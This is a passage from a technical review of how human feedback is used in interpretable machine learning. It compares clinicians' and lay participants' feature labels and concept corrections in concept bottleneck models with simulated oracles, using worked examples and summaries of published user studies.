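To find a clinician's sincere mistake, someone has to compare the finished definition with the clinician's own judgements of whole patients. Repeating the question or asking colleagues won't reveal it. To simulate such a mistake, a researcher needs one answer key for features and another for patients, and has to know how much the two differ in real people.

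The wording of the question may contribute to such mistakes. *Learning from Labeled Features for Document Filtering* (2014) describes a study on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which workers saw a topic and ten candidate features. In one task they picked the "relevant" features, and in another the "necessary" and the "sufficient" ones. Type II diabetes is relevant to overweight, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Lage and Doshi-Velez ask whether a code should be associated with a concept, which sounds like a question about relevance, but their program treats every yes as if the code were sufficient. The question "Would this code alone convince you that the patient is overweight?" would match that rule better, and might have got a different answer about the glucose test.

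### What a wrong yes costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of 10,000 patients have anxiety. The current definition applies to 1,000 patients, 900 of whom have anxiety. The user then accepts a code that adds another 800 patients, only 240 of whom do.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with anxiety, found | 900 | 1,140 |
| Patients without anxiety, wrongly included | 100 | 660 |
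| Accuracy | 88.0% | 84.8% |
| Sensitivity | 45.0% | 57.0% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 90.0% | 63.3% |

Accuracy falls by 3.2 points but balanced accuracy rises by 2.5, so whether the acceptance was a mistake depends on the measure. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity), which is common in research on text, stays at exactly 0.60.

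The disagreement follows a simple rule. Let a new code add n patients, h of whom have the concept. Let P be the number of all patients with the concept and Q the number without it. Then

change in accuracy = (h − (n − h)) / (P + Q)

change in balanced accuracy = ½ · (h/P − (n − h)/Q)

Accuracy rises only if more than half of the added patients have the concept, whereas balanced accuracy rises if the share who have it, h/n, exceeds the share in the whole population, P/(P + Q). Here 30% of the added patients have anxiety, compared with 20% of all patients, so accuracy falls and balanced accuracy rises. Many codes that merely correlate with a concept will also fall between the two thresholds, and these are the codes that the psychiatrist found hard to judge.

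The right measure depends on what the definition is for. A clinician who sees "has anxiety" beside a patient's name cares about positive predictive value. Before the acceptance, one such label in ten was wrong, and afterwards more than one in three. Someone looking for patients to invite to a follow-up might accept the higher error rate to find 240 more people who need one. The workshop paper treats the psychiatrist's borderline cases as a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and suggests coaching users or giving them guidance. The program already has a count of the patients each code would add and could easily show it next to the question as guidance, though it has no count of how many of them have the concept.

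Wrong rejections usually do less damage. A patient with anxiety often has several relevant codes, so if one is missing from the list, another may still catch the patient. For a patient without anxiety, a single bad code is enough to trigger the definition, and no other code can undo it. If codes occurred independently of one another, the two kinds of error would combine like this:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_k)

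specificity = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_k)

Here s_i is the share of patients with the concept who have code i, and e_i is the share among patients without it. Suppose that every good code occurs in 30% of the 2,000 patients with anxiety and in 1% of the other 8,000, and that a bad code occurs in 10% of those 8,000. The number of additional patients whom the definition gets wrong is then:

| | List of 5 good codes | List of 10 good codes |
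|---|---|---|
| User wrongly rejects one of the good codes | 144 missed | 24 missed |
| User wrongly accepts the bad code | 761 wrongly included | 724 wrongly included |

With a longer list, wrongly rejecting a good code does almost no harm, but wrongly accepting a bad one does nearly as much harm as with a shorter list. The table leaves out the few patients with anxiety that the bad code would also add. Real codes do not occur independently, but where good codes overlap more than they would by chance, losing one matters even less.

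A wrong rejection can do more harm when the list is still short, because each code then matters a great deal. It also affects later proposals, because the program favours features that resemble accepted ones. In the earlier example, lorazepam and clonazepam had a similarity of 0.2. If these are the only codes that matter, accepting clonazepam gives lorazepam a 52% chance of acceptance, and wrongly rejecting clonazepam lowers that to 48%. The program proposes the highest-ranked candidate, so even this small difference may decide which one that is. Wrong acceptances also affect later proposals. Pravastatin came up only because the psychiatrist had accepted high blood lipids as part of the definition of overweight.

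A stricter rule, such as requiring two codes instead of one, could limit the damage. The earlier version of the program could apply such a rule, since it tried minimum counts from 1 to 20 for each concept. But it kept the count that gave the best task accuracy, which may not be the one that best fits the user's idea of the concept.

### How people's answers compare with an oracle's

How much this matters depends on how often clinicians accept codes they shouldn't. The closest evidence comes from people who labelled words, mostly to sort news stories, forum posts or reviews.

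Raghavan and colleagues recruited six graduate students and two employees of a technology company. The study used five tasks, including telling baseball posts from hockey posts and recognising news about Hurricane Mitch. For each task, the researchers took the 20 words or phrases that best separated the classes according to the full set of labelled documents, and mixed them with weaker ones. The participants saw these words and phrases one at a time and marked each as "relevant" or "not relevant/don't know". They judged documents only afterwards, so that reading the documents couldn't help them judge the words.

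On average, 58% of the features that participants marked as relevant were among the oracle's 20, and participants found 65% of those 20. The papers call these figures precision and recall, which correspond to positive predictive value and sensitivity. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 35% and 38%. Participants also agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But they differed a good deal in how many features they marked, which Raghavan and colleagues attribute to some people being more cautious than others about saying yes. If any one feature on a list is enough to meet a definition, that difference in caution would directly change what the definition covers.

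One participant had no background in finance and kept confusing news about earnings with news about acquisitions. She still found 14 of the 20 useful features for earnings, and wrongly marked five others as useful. So a person can label features well but cases poorly, at least when the task is to pick words that distinguish two classes. A concept definition needs the two kinds of judgement to match.

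Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, had three people label 100 words and 100 documents for each of three tasks, such as separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs. The participants could assign a word to a class or discard it. They labelled 96% of the words that the oracle accepted, but the oracle accepted only 62% of the words they labelled. The lowest acceptance rate for one person on one task was 41%.

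In both studies, the oracle would have rejected about four in ten of the features that people accepted. Not all of these were mistakes. Raghavan and colleagues' oracle stopped at 20 features, so it would reject a good word ranked 25th. Druck and colleagues made their oracle conservative on purpose, and found on inspection that the extra words were moderately relevant. But a moderately relevant feature can still be a mistake, such as type II diabetes as a sign of being overweight.

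These acceptances did little harm because of how the learning methods used them. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the counts of marked words by ten, which favours those words but still lets the classifier learn from the labelled documents not to rely on them. Druck and colleagues trained their model with the expectation that about 90% of the documents with a labelled word belong to the corresponding class, and they penalized departures from this expectation rather than forbidding them. A rule that applies as soon as one code appears does not allow such adjustments.

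Raghavan and colleagues then measured what the imperfect answers were worth. They stored each participant's answers and had a program replay them during training, so the simulated user had a real person's opinions. Averaging their F1 scores over the five tasks gives:

| Feature labels | After 7 labelled documents | After 22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| From participants | 0.56 | 0.67 |
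| From the oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The participants' answers were thus as useful as the oracle's at first and somewhat less useful later. Replaying stored answers is a useful compromise between an oracle and a live study because it allows repeated runs with realistic mistakes. However, when the program queried a feature the participant had never seen, the replay treated it as unmarked.

Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, objected that such studies had only a handful of participants, some of whom knew about machine learning. They recruited 43 people with no background in it and let them point out any words or phrases they considered important, instead of asking them to judge proposed ones. Their labels were worse than the oracle's, but adding them still consistently improved the predictions. Again, the researchers had designed the learning method to tolerate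 poor labels.

*Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) is a more recent study, and the closest to Lage and Doshi-Velez's loop. Its program proposes simple rules, for instance that a review containing a certain word is positive, and asks a person whether each rule is useful. It learns from the answers which rules to propose next. Nine people with a computer science background used it on Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews. The study also ran the same loop with a simulated oracle, which accepted any rule that was right at least 70% of the time. After about 100 answers, the classifiers trained with people's answers did nearly as well as those trained with the oracle's. A similar study with photographs gave consistent results.

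The simulated user passed this kind of check, which the simulated psychiatrist never had. Three differences limit what this result implies for concept definitions. First, most English speakers can tell whether a word suggests a good review, and the star ratings provide a correct answer, whereas the meaning of "overweight" in a hospital record is partly up to the clinician. Second, Boecking and colleagues combined the accepted rules in a statistical model that estimates how reliable each one is, so the other rules could outweigh a bad one. Third, the results converged only after about 100 answers, while Lage and Doshi-Velez allow ten per concept.

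### Time per answer

On speed, the studies agree that features are quicker to label than whole cases, though by very different margins:

| Study | Per feature or rule | Per document | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and colleagues (mean) | 2.8 s | 14.3 s | 5.1 |
| Druck and colleagues (mean) | – | – | 3.7 |
| Boecking and colleagues, Amazon (median) | 4.2 s | 7.9 s | 1.9 |
| Boecking and colleagues, IMDB (median) | 3.2 s | 19 s | 5.9 |

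The mean times for Amazon were closer still, at 8.3 and 10.3 seconds, so a few rules must have taken much longer than the rest. The psychiatrist described the same pattern, in which most answers were instant but some were hard. An average from easy words may therefore underestimate the time needed for a list of codes with many borderline cases.

Raghavan and colleagues' participants answered questions about features more quickly than questions about documents, but did not find them easier. On a scale from 0 (most difficult) to 5 (very easy), they rated features 3.8 and documents 4.2, and those who knew little about a topic found the features very hard. One participant thought that the words would have meant more in context. Boecking and colleagues provided up to four snippets of text in which the rule applied, but told participants to look at them only if necessary. A hospital system could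 do the same with excerpts from patients' records. This would take time, but it might prevent some sincere mistakes, since the clinician would see examples of the patients whom a code brings in.

### Word-level feedback in topic models

Accuracy figures don't show how people react when an interactive topic model, such as the anchor method described earlier, doesn't do what they asked. For the doctoral dissertation *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner (2020) interviewed people who were refining a model of ten topics in complaints about airlines on Twitter. They used simple changes to individual words most often and also judged them the most useful. The exception was changing the order of words, which only two of the ten people who did it counted among the most useful tools. The general preference for simple word changes supports Lage and Doshi-Velez's decision to ask about single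 features.

In a further study, Renner compared three ways of building users' changes into the model. Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by models that failed to follow their instructions. They were divided over unexpected changes elsewhere in the model, which some welcomed because the changes brought up interesting information. The feature-labelling loop should do well by these standards, because an accepted code always enters the list, the other lists don't change, and a proposal takes about two seconds. For comparison, Lage and Doshi-Velez cite a report by Lund and colleagues that participants could not complete a task when updates took more than ten seconds.

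Users may also expect the program to correct its own mistakes. In an experiment with 178 participants, Renner showed people a poor email classifier and asked whether it would now correctly label an email it had previously mislabelled. Many of those who could not give feedback thought it would. A clinician with the same expectation might accept a doubtful code and trust the program to drop it later, but the program never removes a code from a list.

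## Concept corrections by an oracle, by uncertain annotators and by dermatologists

A concept correction applies to only one case, unlike a feature label, so someone has to repeat the work for each new patient or photograph. Researchers usually measure the benefit by the model's task accuracy after correction. Accuracy rises substantially when an oracle supplies the corrections, and less dependably when they come from real people's answers. When dermatologists and card players decided for themselves what to change, accuracy mostly stayed level or fell.

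### The oracle's corrections

Koh and colleagues had in mind a radiologist who checks the model's concept values and fixes the wrong ones, but they tested the idea with an oracle. Each knee x-ray has ten concepts, and the label is a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. The oracle replaced the predicted values one concept at a time, and f recomputed the grade after each replacement. The researchers had worked out the order of the concepts on a separate set of images and used the same order for every x-ray.

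Before any correction, the root mean squared error (roughly, the typical distance between the predicted and the recorded grade) was just over 0.4. Two corrections reduced it to about 0.3. The bird model, which tells 200 species apart using 112 yes-or-no concepts, also improved substantially, but only after several rounds. For this model, the oracle answered for a whole group of concepts at a time, such as all those for wing colour. It took the groups in random order and skipped any part of the bird that wasn't visible in the photograph.

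Most of the recorded x-ray concepts came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They added that showing this definitively "would require more careful human studies".

In both datasets, the oracle's labels probably make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. Radiologists use the ten x-ray signs directly to assign the grade, so the oracle gave the model part of the reasoning behind the label it had to predict. For the birds, the researchers had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A corrected value therefore gives the model information about the species even if the photograph shows something else. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic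 both for this reason and because the experiment assumed that experts make no mistakes.

Even with true values, the benefit depended on how f was trained. One version of f learned from the recorded concept values, and another from the values that g predicted. The first had the lower error once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts, but did slightly worse with no corrections, because it had never seen predicted values in training. In a third version, f and g were trained together, with much more weight on predicting the final grade than on predicting the concepts. Its concept values matched the real concepts so poorly that replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error.

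### What later oracle tests take for granted

Later papers still assumed an oracle. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) refers to "the common assumption that humans provide correct concept values", and *Selective Concept Models* (2023) assumes that experts identify concept values with perfect accuracy.

Unlike a person, an oracle also doesn't tire of making corrections. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a standard bird model needs an average of 13 corrections per image to get from about 68% accuracy to 90%. They attribute much of this to the fact that each correction affects only one concept. For example, confirming that a bird's wing is white doesn't change the model's prediction about its belly, although wing and belly color are often related. They added a small network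 that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. In some tests, it cut the corrections needed for a given accuracy by more than 70%.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, pursues the same aim by assuming that cases fall into hidden types, such as people who have dressed up. In Park's illustration, three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without earrings. When a user reports earrings, the model therefore raises the probability that the person has dressed up, and with it the probability of a necklace. This saves the user work, but it would also spread mistakes, because a user who wrongly reports earrings would push the model towards a necklace that isn't there.

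The oracle also has the advantage of not having to find the errors. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested a cancer-imaging model in what it calls an "idealized clinician-in-the-loop workflow", in which a program replaced every wrong concept value with the recorded one. This raised the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it) by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper lists as a limitation that the program had advance information about which values were wrong.

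*NeRD* (2026) has a section on "clinician intervention" for skin images, but the corrections came from stored annotations. The program changed concepts only in the 73 cases where the model had got both the diagnosis and at least one concept wrong. Selecting cases this way requires knowing which diagnoses are wrong, and a clinician who knew that would hardly need the model. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case, but it could not have fallen because the program left every correctly diagnosed case unchanged.

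*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) illustrates what can happen without this protection. For every bird photograph in the test set, a program strengthened all the concepts that the stored labels listed as present. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The changes corrected 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong, or roughly 830 photographs corrected and 440 made wrong. So even true information about concepts can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and more than half of the corrections only offset these new errors.

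### Annotators who say how sure they are

Concept values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a radiologist who thinks an x-ray probably shows a lesion could enter 0.7 instead of 1. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied how models handle such answers. It mostly used concept embedding models, a variant that describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single one and works better when the concepts don't capture everything the label depends on.

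They started with simulated uncertainty, for which they made a dataset called UMNIST out of handwritten zeros and ones. Each case has ten digits. The ten concepts record whether each digit is a one, and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ, between 0 and 1, controls the uncertainty:

concept value for a one: drawn evenly from the range 1 − δ to 1

concept value for a zero: drawn evenly from the range 0 to δ

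The program changes the image to match the value. If a one gets the value 0.7, the program blends 70% of its image with 30% of the image of a randomly chosen zero.

Up to δ = 0.5, the value is always on the right side of one half, so this simulated user may be unsure but is never wrong. Above 0.5, some values fall on the wrong side, one in six at δ = 0.6 and half at δ = 1. Even low uncertainty made corrections much less useful, and Collins and colleagues point to a particularly sharp drop at 0.6. Training the models on uncertain concept values helped, even when the level of uncertainty was different at test time, but training on too much uncertainty was harmful. When the models could learn only half of the concepts, correcting a standard concept bottleneck model lowered its accuracy, and uncertainty lowered it further.

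Even this simulated user is more precise than any person, because it always gives the digit's exact share of the blend. To get closer to real doubt, the researchers used the original annotations of the bird photographs, in which people had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels had to be converted to numbers for the model, and the number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed the accuracy dramatically. An annotator who answered "probably" about a beak's shape may have been hesitating between only two shapes, and spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the corrections considerably less useful.

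Collins and colleagues therefore collected new answers in which people gave the numbers themselves. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each to describe two bird photographs. For each one, participants went through 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or tail shape, ticked the options that seemed plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each was. The dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 such answers. It is a demanding test because about half of the photographs were ones that all of the researchers' models had tended to get wrong.

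Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the options they gave 70% were right about 70% of the time, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Easy answers, such as 0% for purple, partly explain the good average. On the whole, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much. Many answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, and the bars started at 50. People who described the same photograph often disagreed, especially about the shape and pattern of the wings. Some of the apparent errors may not be people's fault, because answers were again judged against the average for the species, so a participant who was rightly unsure about a hidden wing could be marked down.

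A program then entered these stored answers as corrections, choosing the next concept either at random or by a rule called Skyline. Skyline uses the correct species and all of the participant's answers to pick the answer that will help most. No real system could use it, since it would need to know the species beforehand. Under Skyline, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell, as the program ran out of helpful answers and had to enter the harmful ones. Answers about the colour of the bird's upper parts were often among the harmful ones. Models trained on uncertain labels lost less of the gain, though they still lost some. Collins and colleagues show these results in graphs without percentages, so they give no exact figure for how much of the oracle's gain survived.

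The models also couldn't use all of the participants' feedback. Koh and colleagues had cut the 312 bird concepts to 112 to avoid rarely used ones, and later work usually does the same. But the participants assigned substantial probability to options that this step removes.

CUB-S replaces the oracle's knowledge with that of real people, much as Raghavan and colleagues did when they replayed participants' answers about words. But the participants never saw the model's values or decided which ones to change.

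### Models that decide when to ask

If some human answers help and others harm, a model could learn to ask only when a person is more likely than the model to be right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model defer to a person in this way on each concept and on the final label. They call it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work did, that an expert is always available, notices when a correction is needed and always gives the right one.

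Their training penalises the model for its own mistakes when it answers, and for the expert's mistakes when it asks. Asking also costs a fixed amount, λ. For a single concept, the ideal choice comes down to comparing two numbers:

cost of answering = chance that the model is wrong

cost of asking = λ + chance that the expert is wrong

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a striped wing. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.25. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time, λ has to be below 0.10.

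Pugnana and colleagues did not recruit any experts. They simulated some and took others from existing data:

| Dataset | Expert's answers about concepts | Expert's answers about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Generated data | Right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time | Right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time |
| CIFAR-10H (everyday photographs in ten classes) | Oracle | People's recorded answers |
| Bird photographs | Drawn at random, based on how certain the original annotators were | Oracle |

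(Two of the paper's captions have the last two experts the wrong way round, as perfect where they are fallible and fallible where they are perfect.)

Answers from real people helped with the everyday photographs. The 16 concepts can't distinguish a cat from a deer, for example, so it makes sense to ask a person for the label. With no penalty for asking, the system was right 98.4% of the time, although the model still labelled 82% of the photographs itself. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, accuracy dropped to 82.9%. However, these people were asked only to name the object in the picture, not to judge concepts.

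The bird experiment is the one in which answers about concepts could be wrong. When the penalty for handing over a decision was low, the model mostly handed the species over to the oracle, so accuracy was almost perfect. At higher penalties, a model that could hand over both concepts and species did no better than one that could hand over only species. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is no advantage in handing concepts over to people who may get them wrong. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model handed over five of the 112 concepts. Blades of grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was hardly visible, so a person looking at the same photograph would also find these concepts hard to judge.

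The simulation also hides how much labeling a real expert would have to do. To learn when an expert is right, the model needs that expert's answers for the training cases. A program produces these instantly, but a dermatologist would have to label concepts in a large number of images before the model could learn when to consult them.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections while working on a task. They describe their two studies as the first in which people used concept bottleneck models this way.

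In the first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images of skin lesions showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model provided a second opinion, along with its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Every participant could change these values. Half of the design also included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced a concept.

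The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack each. In every game but the first, a model suggested moves based on the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. There were eight groups of 13 participants. Four groups had an accurate model and four had an inaccurate one, which the researchers had trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Within each set of four, the first group saw only the suggested move, the second also saw the concepts, the third could also change them, and the fourth had all of this plus saliency maps. The 52 people in the third and fourth groups of each set could therefore make corrections.

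| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 91.2% | 88.5% (70% on the ten images in the study) |
| Blackjack, accurate | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Blackjack, inaccurate | 96.4% | 81.3% |

At one point in their results, Furby and colleagues mistakenly give the blackjack models' concept accuracies, 99.8% and 96.4%, as their task accuracies. This error can make players seem to have trusted the inaccurate model much too little. They agreed with it on 74.6% of moves, which is 22 points below 96.4% but only 7 points below the model's actual task accuracy.

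Participants changed a concept by moving a slider between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model updated its suggestion immediately. Seven of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them at least once. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the participant moved that slider only once for the case and left it within 0.1 of either end. They counted everything else as exploration, in which people try out how the model reacts:

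| | Changes | Error correction | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Players with the accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 |
| Players with the inaccurate model | 159 | 72 | 87 |

By this count, 48% of the clinicians' changes and 66% of the players' were exploratory. The rule is based only on how people moved the slider, not on whether the model had been wrong. A clinician who spots a real error and cautiously sets "plaque" to 0.8 counts as exploring, while one who sets it to 0 to see what the model would predict without the plaque, and leaves it there, counts as correcting. Still, the difference between the two blackjack models makes sense, since players had very little to correct in the accurate one.

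The clinicians also made few changes, moving a slider in only 32 of their 120 diagnoses and changing two or three concepts each time. An oracle that needs 13 corrections per bird is therefore a poor guide to how much work people will do. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues then repeated Koh's test with these human corrections and compared the model's accuracy on the same cases before and after. For the skin lesions, accuracy after one to three changes was mostly close to the original or below it. For the accurate blackjack model, it fell slightly at first and then steeply, though with wide margins of error. Only the inaccurate blackjack model was as accurate or more accurate after corrections. Concept values improved more often than accuracy did. With the clinicians and with the inaccurate blackjack model, the concepts' positive predictive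 value and sensitivity rose or stayed the same.

The participants' own decisions also changed little. Clinicians who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, versus 78.0% for those who didn't. The blackjack players who did best saw the accurate model's concepts but couldn't change them. They chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggested move.

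### How concepts can improve while the diagnosis doesn't

The result seems odd, because the model predicts from the concepts alone. A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that a model uses four concepts with the following invented weights, and that the constant b is −0.5:

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black colour | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irregular border | +1.5 | 0 | 1 |
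| Crust | −1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The lesion is a melanoma, and the model predicts melanoma whenever w·c + b is above 0. A clinician now corrects the three missed concepts one after another, starting at the bottom of the list:

| | Concepts right | w·c + b | Probability of melanoma | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 62% | Right |
| Scale corrected | 2 of 4 | 0.4 | 60% | Right |
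| Crust corrected as well | 3 of 4 | −0.8 | 31% | Wrong |
| Border corrected as well | 4 of 4 | 0.7 | 67% | Right |

Correcting "scale" improves the concepts but barely affects the diagnosis, because its weight is so small. Correcting "crust" makes the diagnosis wrong, because the model had missed one sign in favour of melanoma and one against it, and these errors cancelled out until one was fixed. An oracle that works through the whole list also fixes the other error, but a clinician who stops after two corrections, as Furby's participants typically did, is left with better concepts but a worse diagnosis.

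Furby and colleagues similarly suspect that the model and the participants rely on different concepts, so that people correct the concepts they consider important rather than those that most affect the model's diagnosis. This fits the fact that so few changes altered the diagnosis. If this mismatch is the main cause, showing clinicians the weights might help, since they could see that "scale" hardly affects the diagnosis and "irregular border" does.

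Exploration may also explain part of the result. When a player sets the dealer's card to a false value to see what the model would suggest, and then makes a move, the model's accuracy "after correction" includes its answer to the false value. This looks like a failed correction, although the player may have learned something useful. Koh's measure makes sense for an oracle, which only moves values towards the truth, but it is much less meaningful when people use the same controls to explore how the model responds.

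The accurate blackjack model was also right 98.9% of the time, so nearly any change to its suggestions would make it worse. The corrections helped the inaccurate model, which was wrong on almost one hand in five. *NeRD*'s program had a similar advantage by design, because it changed only cases that the model had got wrong.

These explanations call for different remedies. One could tell them apart by having an oracle correct the same concepts in the same cases. If the diagnosis then improved, the problem would be the values that people entered. If not, it would be the model's weights or how few concepts people corrected.

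### Objections to the study

Bogani and colleagues, who published their own, larger studies of people judging emails and birds in 2026, object that the blackjack groups had only 13 people each and that only a minority of these people used the sliders. In the group that had the inaccurate model and sliders but no saliency maps, players who made changes chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With only 13 people, who chose for themselves whether to use the sliders, this gap could easily reflect differences between the players. More experienced or more attentive players may have been more willing to try the sliders.

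Bogani and colleagues also object to using sliders for concepts that are either true or false. The dealer's card is either a ten or not, so it is unclear what a player means by setting "ten" to 0.6, but the model still computes a suggestion from this value. The sliders also affect the count of exploratory changes, because every value between 0.1 and 0.9 counted as exploration. With an on-off switch, the researchers would have had to define exploration differently, and the 66% for blackjack might have been lower.

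The most serious objection is that neither study had a condition without AI support. The clinicians' 78% is better than the model's 70% on the same images, but they might have reached 78% on their own. All of them had both the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show what either contributed. The blackjack players did at least play a first game without the model, in which they chose the right move 74.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% afterwards. But this game always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Bogani and colleagues add that blackjack is hardly typical of the tasks for which people build concept bottleneck models.

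Furby and colleagues' claims about trust, which they measure by agreement with the model, need similar caution. Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they moved a slider and 82% of the cases where they didn't. Since the model was right on 70% of the images, Furby and colleagues infer that making changes helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. It seems just as likely that clinicians moved the sliders when they already disagreed. Agreeing 66% of the time also shows good judgement only if clinicians agreed in the cases where the model was right.

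All five of the paper's statistically significant results come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. Their p-values range from 0.03 to 0.042, and a two-tailed test would ordinarily double them, putting all five above the usual threshold of 0.05. Clinicians who used the sliders did slightly better than those who didn't, but the difference was far from significant even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.46). With 12 clinicians and ten images, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

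## Concept models as decision aids for people judging emails and birds

Bogani and colleagues designed two studies, one with 363 people judging emails and one with 342 people judging birds, to separate the effect of concepts from the effect of having any AI suggestion. People who saw the model's concepts did better than people who worked alone, but most of the gain also appeared when people saw only the model's answer.

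### Four levels of support

In the first study, participants decided whether an email was legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, they decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two, and they did not tell participants which answers were right.

The model used six concepts per task, three pointing to each answer. "Time pressure" suggested a fraudulent email, for example, and "striped chest" a Savannah sparrow. Each participant worked under one of four conditions:

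- **No support:** only the email or photograph.
- **Label only:** also the model's answer.
- **Concepts shown:** also six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others.
- **Changeable concepts:** the same boxes, which participants could click on or off to see whether the model's answer changed.

The label-only condition is needed because participants who see the concepts also see the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time. They could score 80% by copying that answer, even if the concepts were useless.

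| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% |
| Changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

When judging sparrows, people who saw the concepts scored nine points higher than people without support, but the label alone accounted for six of those points.

For emails, all three kinds of support gave significantly better results than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group, while the label-only group did not. Neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, however, so the results don't establish that the concepts caused the improvement. The researchers used a strict correction for making six comparisons, so they could have missed a real benefit of two to four points.

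Dermatologists did show a benefit of about that size. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, first with only the model's label and then with explanations based on dermatological concepts. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them got worse. Since the explanations always came second, a second look at the images may have contributed to the gain.

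### When the model was wrong

Seeing a model's concepts could help people notice when its answer is wrong. For example, a "fraudulent" label is easier to doubt if it depends on a security warning that the email doesn't contain. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group, although they saw the concepts too.

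The sparrow study did not repeat this result. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall averages imply roughly 55% for people shown only the label, 50% for those shown the concepts and nearly 70% for those without support. None of these differences was significant, and they give no sign that seeing the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. When the model was right, 90% of answers were correct with concepts shown, 85% with only the label and 74% without support. The small advantage of concepts over the label alone therefore came from cases the model got right in this study and from cases it got wrong in the other.

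### People's corrections compared with an oracle's

The two studies show how far people's corrections were from an oracle's:

| | Oracle | People, emails | People, sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values changed | 100% | 22% | 33% |
| Right values changed | 0% | 9% | 5% |

People changed wrong values more often than right ones in both tasks. But if most values are right to begin with, even a low rate of mistaken changes can outweigh the useful ones. Let w be the share of values that are wrong. Changes improve the concepts overall only if

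w · (rate for wrong values) > (1 − w) · (rate for right values)

This requires w to be above 29% for emails and above 13% for sparrows. The detection scores that Bogani and colleagues report for their test data imply that about 10% of the values were wrong for emails and 39% for sparrows. Each participant saw 60 values, six for each of ten items, which gives these estimates:

| Per participant | Emails | Sparrows |
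|---|---|---|
| Wrong values at the start | 6 | 23 |
| Wrong values changed | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Right values changed | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The estimated changes add up to 6.2 and 9.5 per person, close to the 6.9 and 9.6 that the researchers recorded. So people probably made the email concepts worse and the sparrow concepts better, as measured against the answer key. Their decisions are consistent with this. They classified 82% of emails correctly when they had changed a concept and 83% when they hadn't. For sparrows, they were correct 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't.

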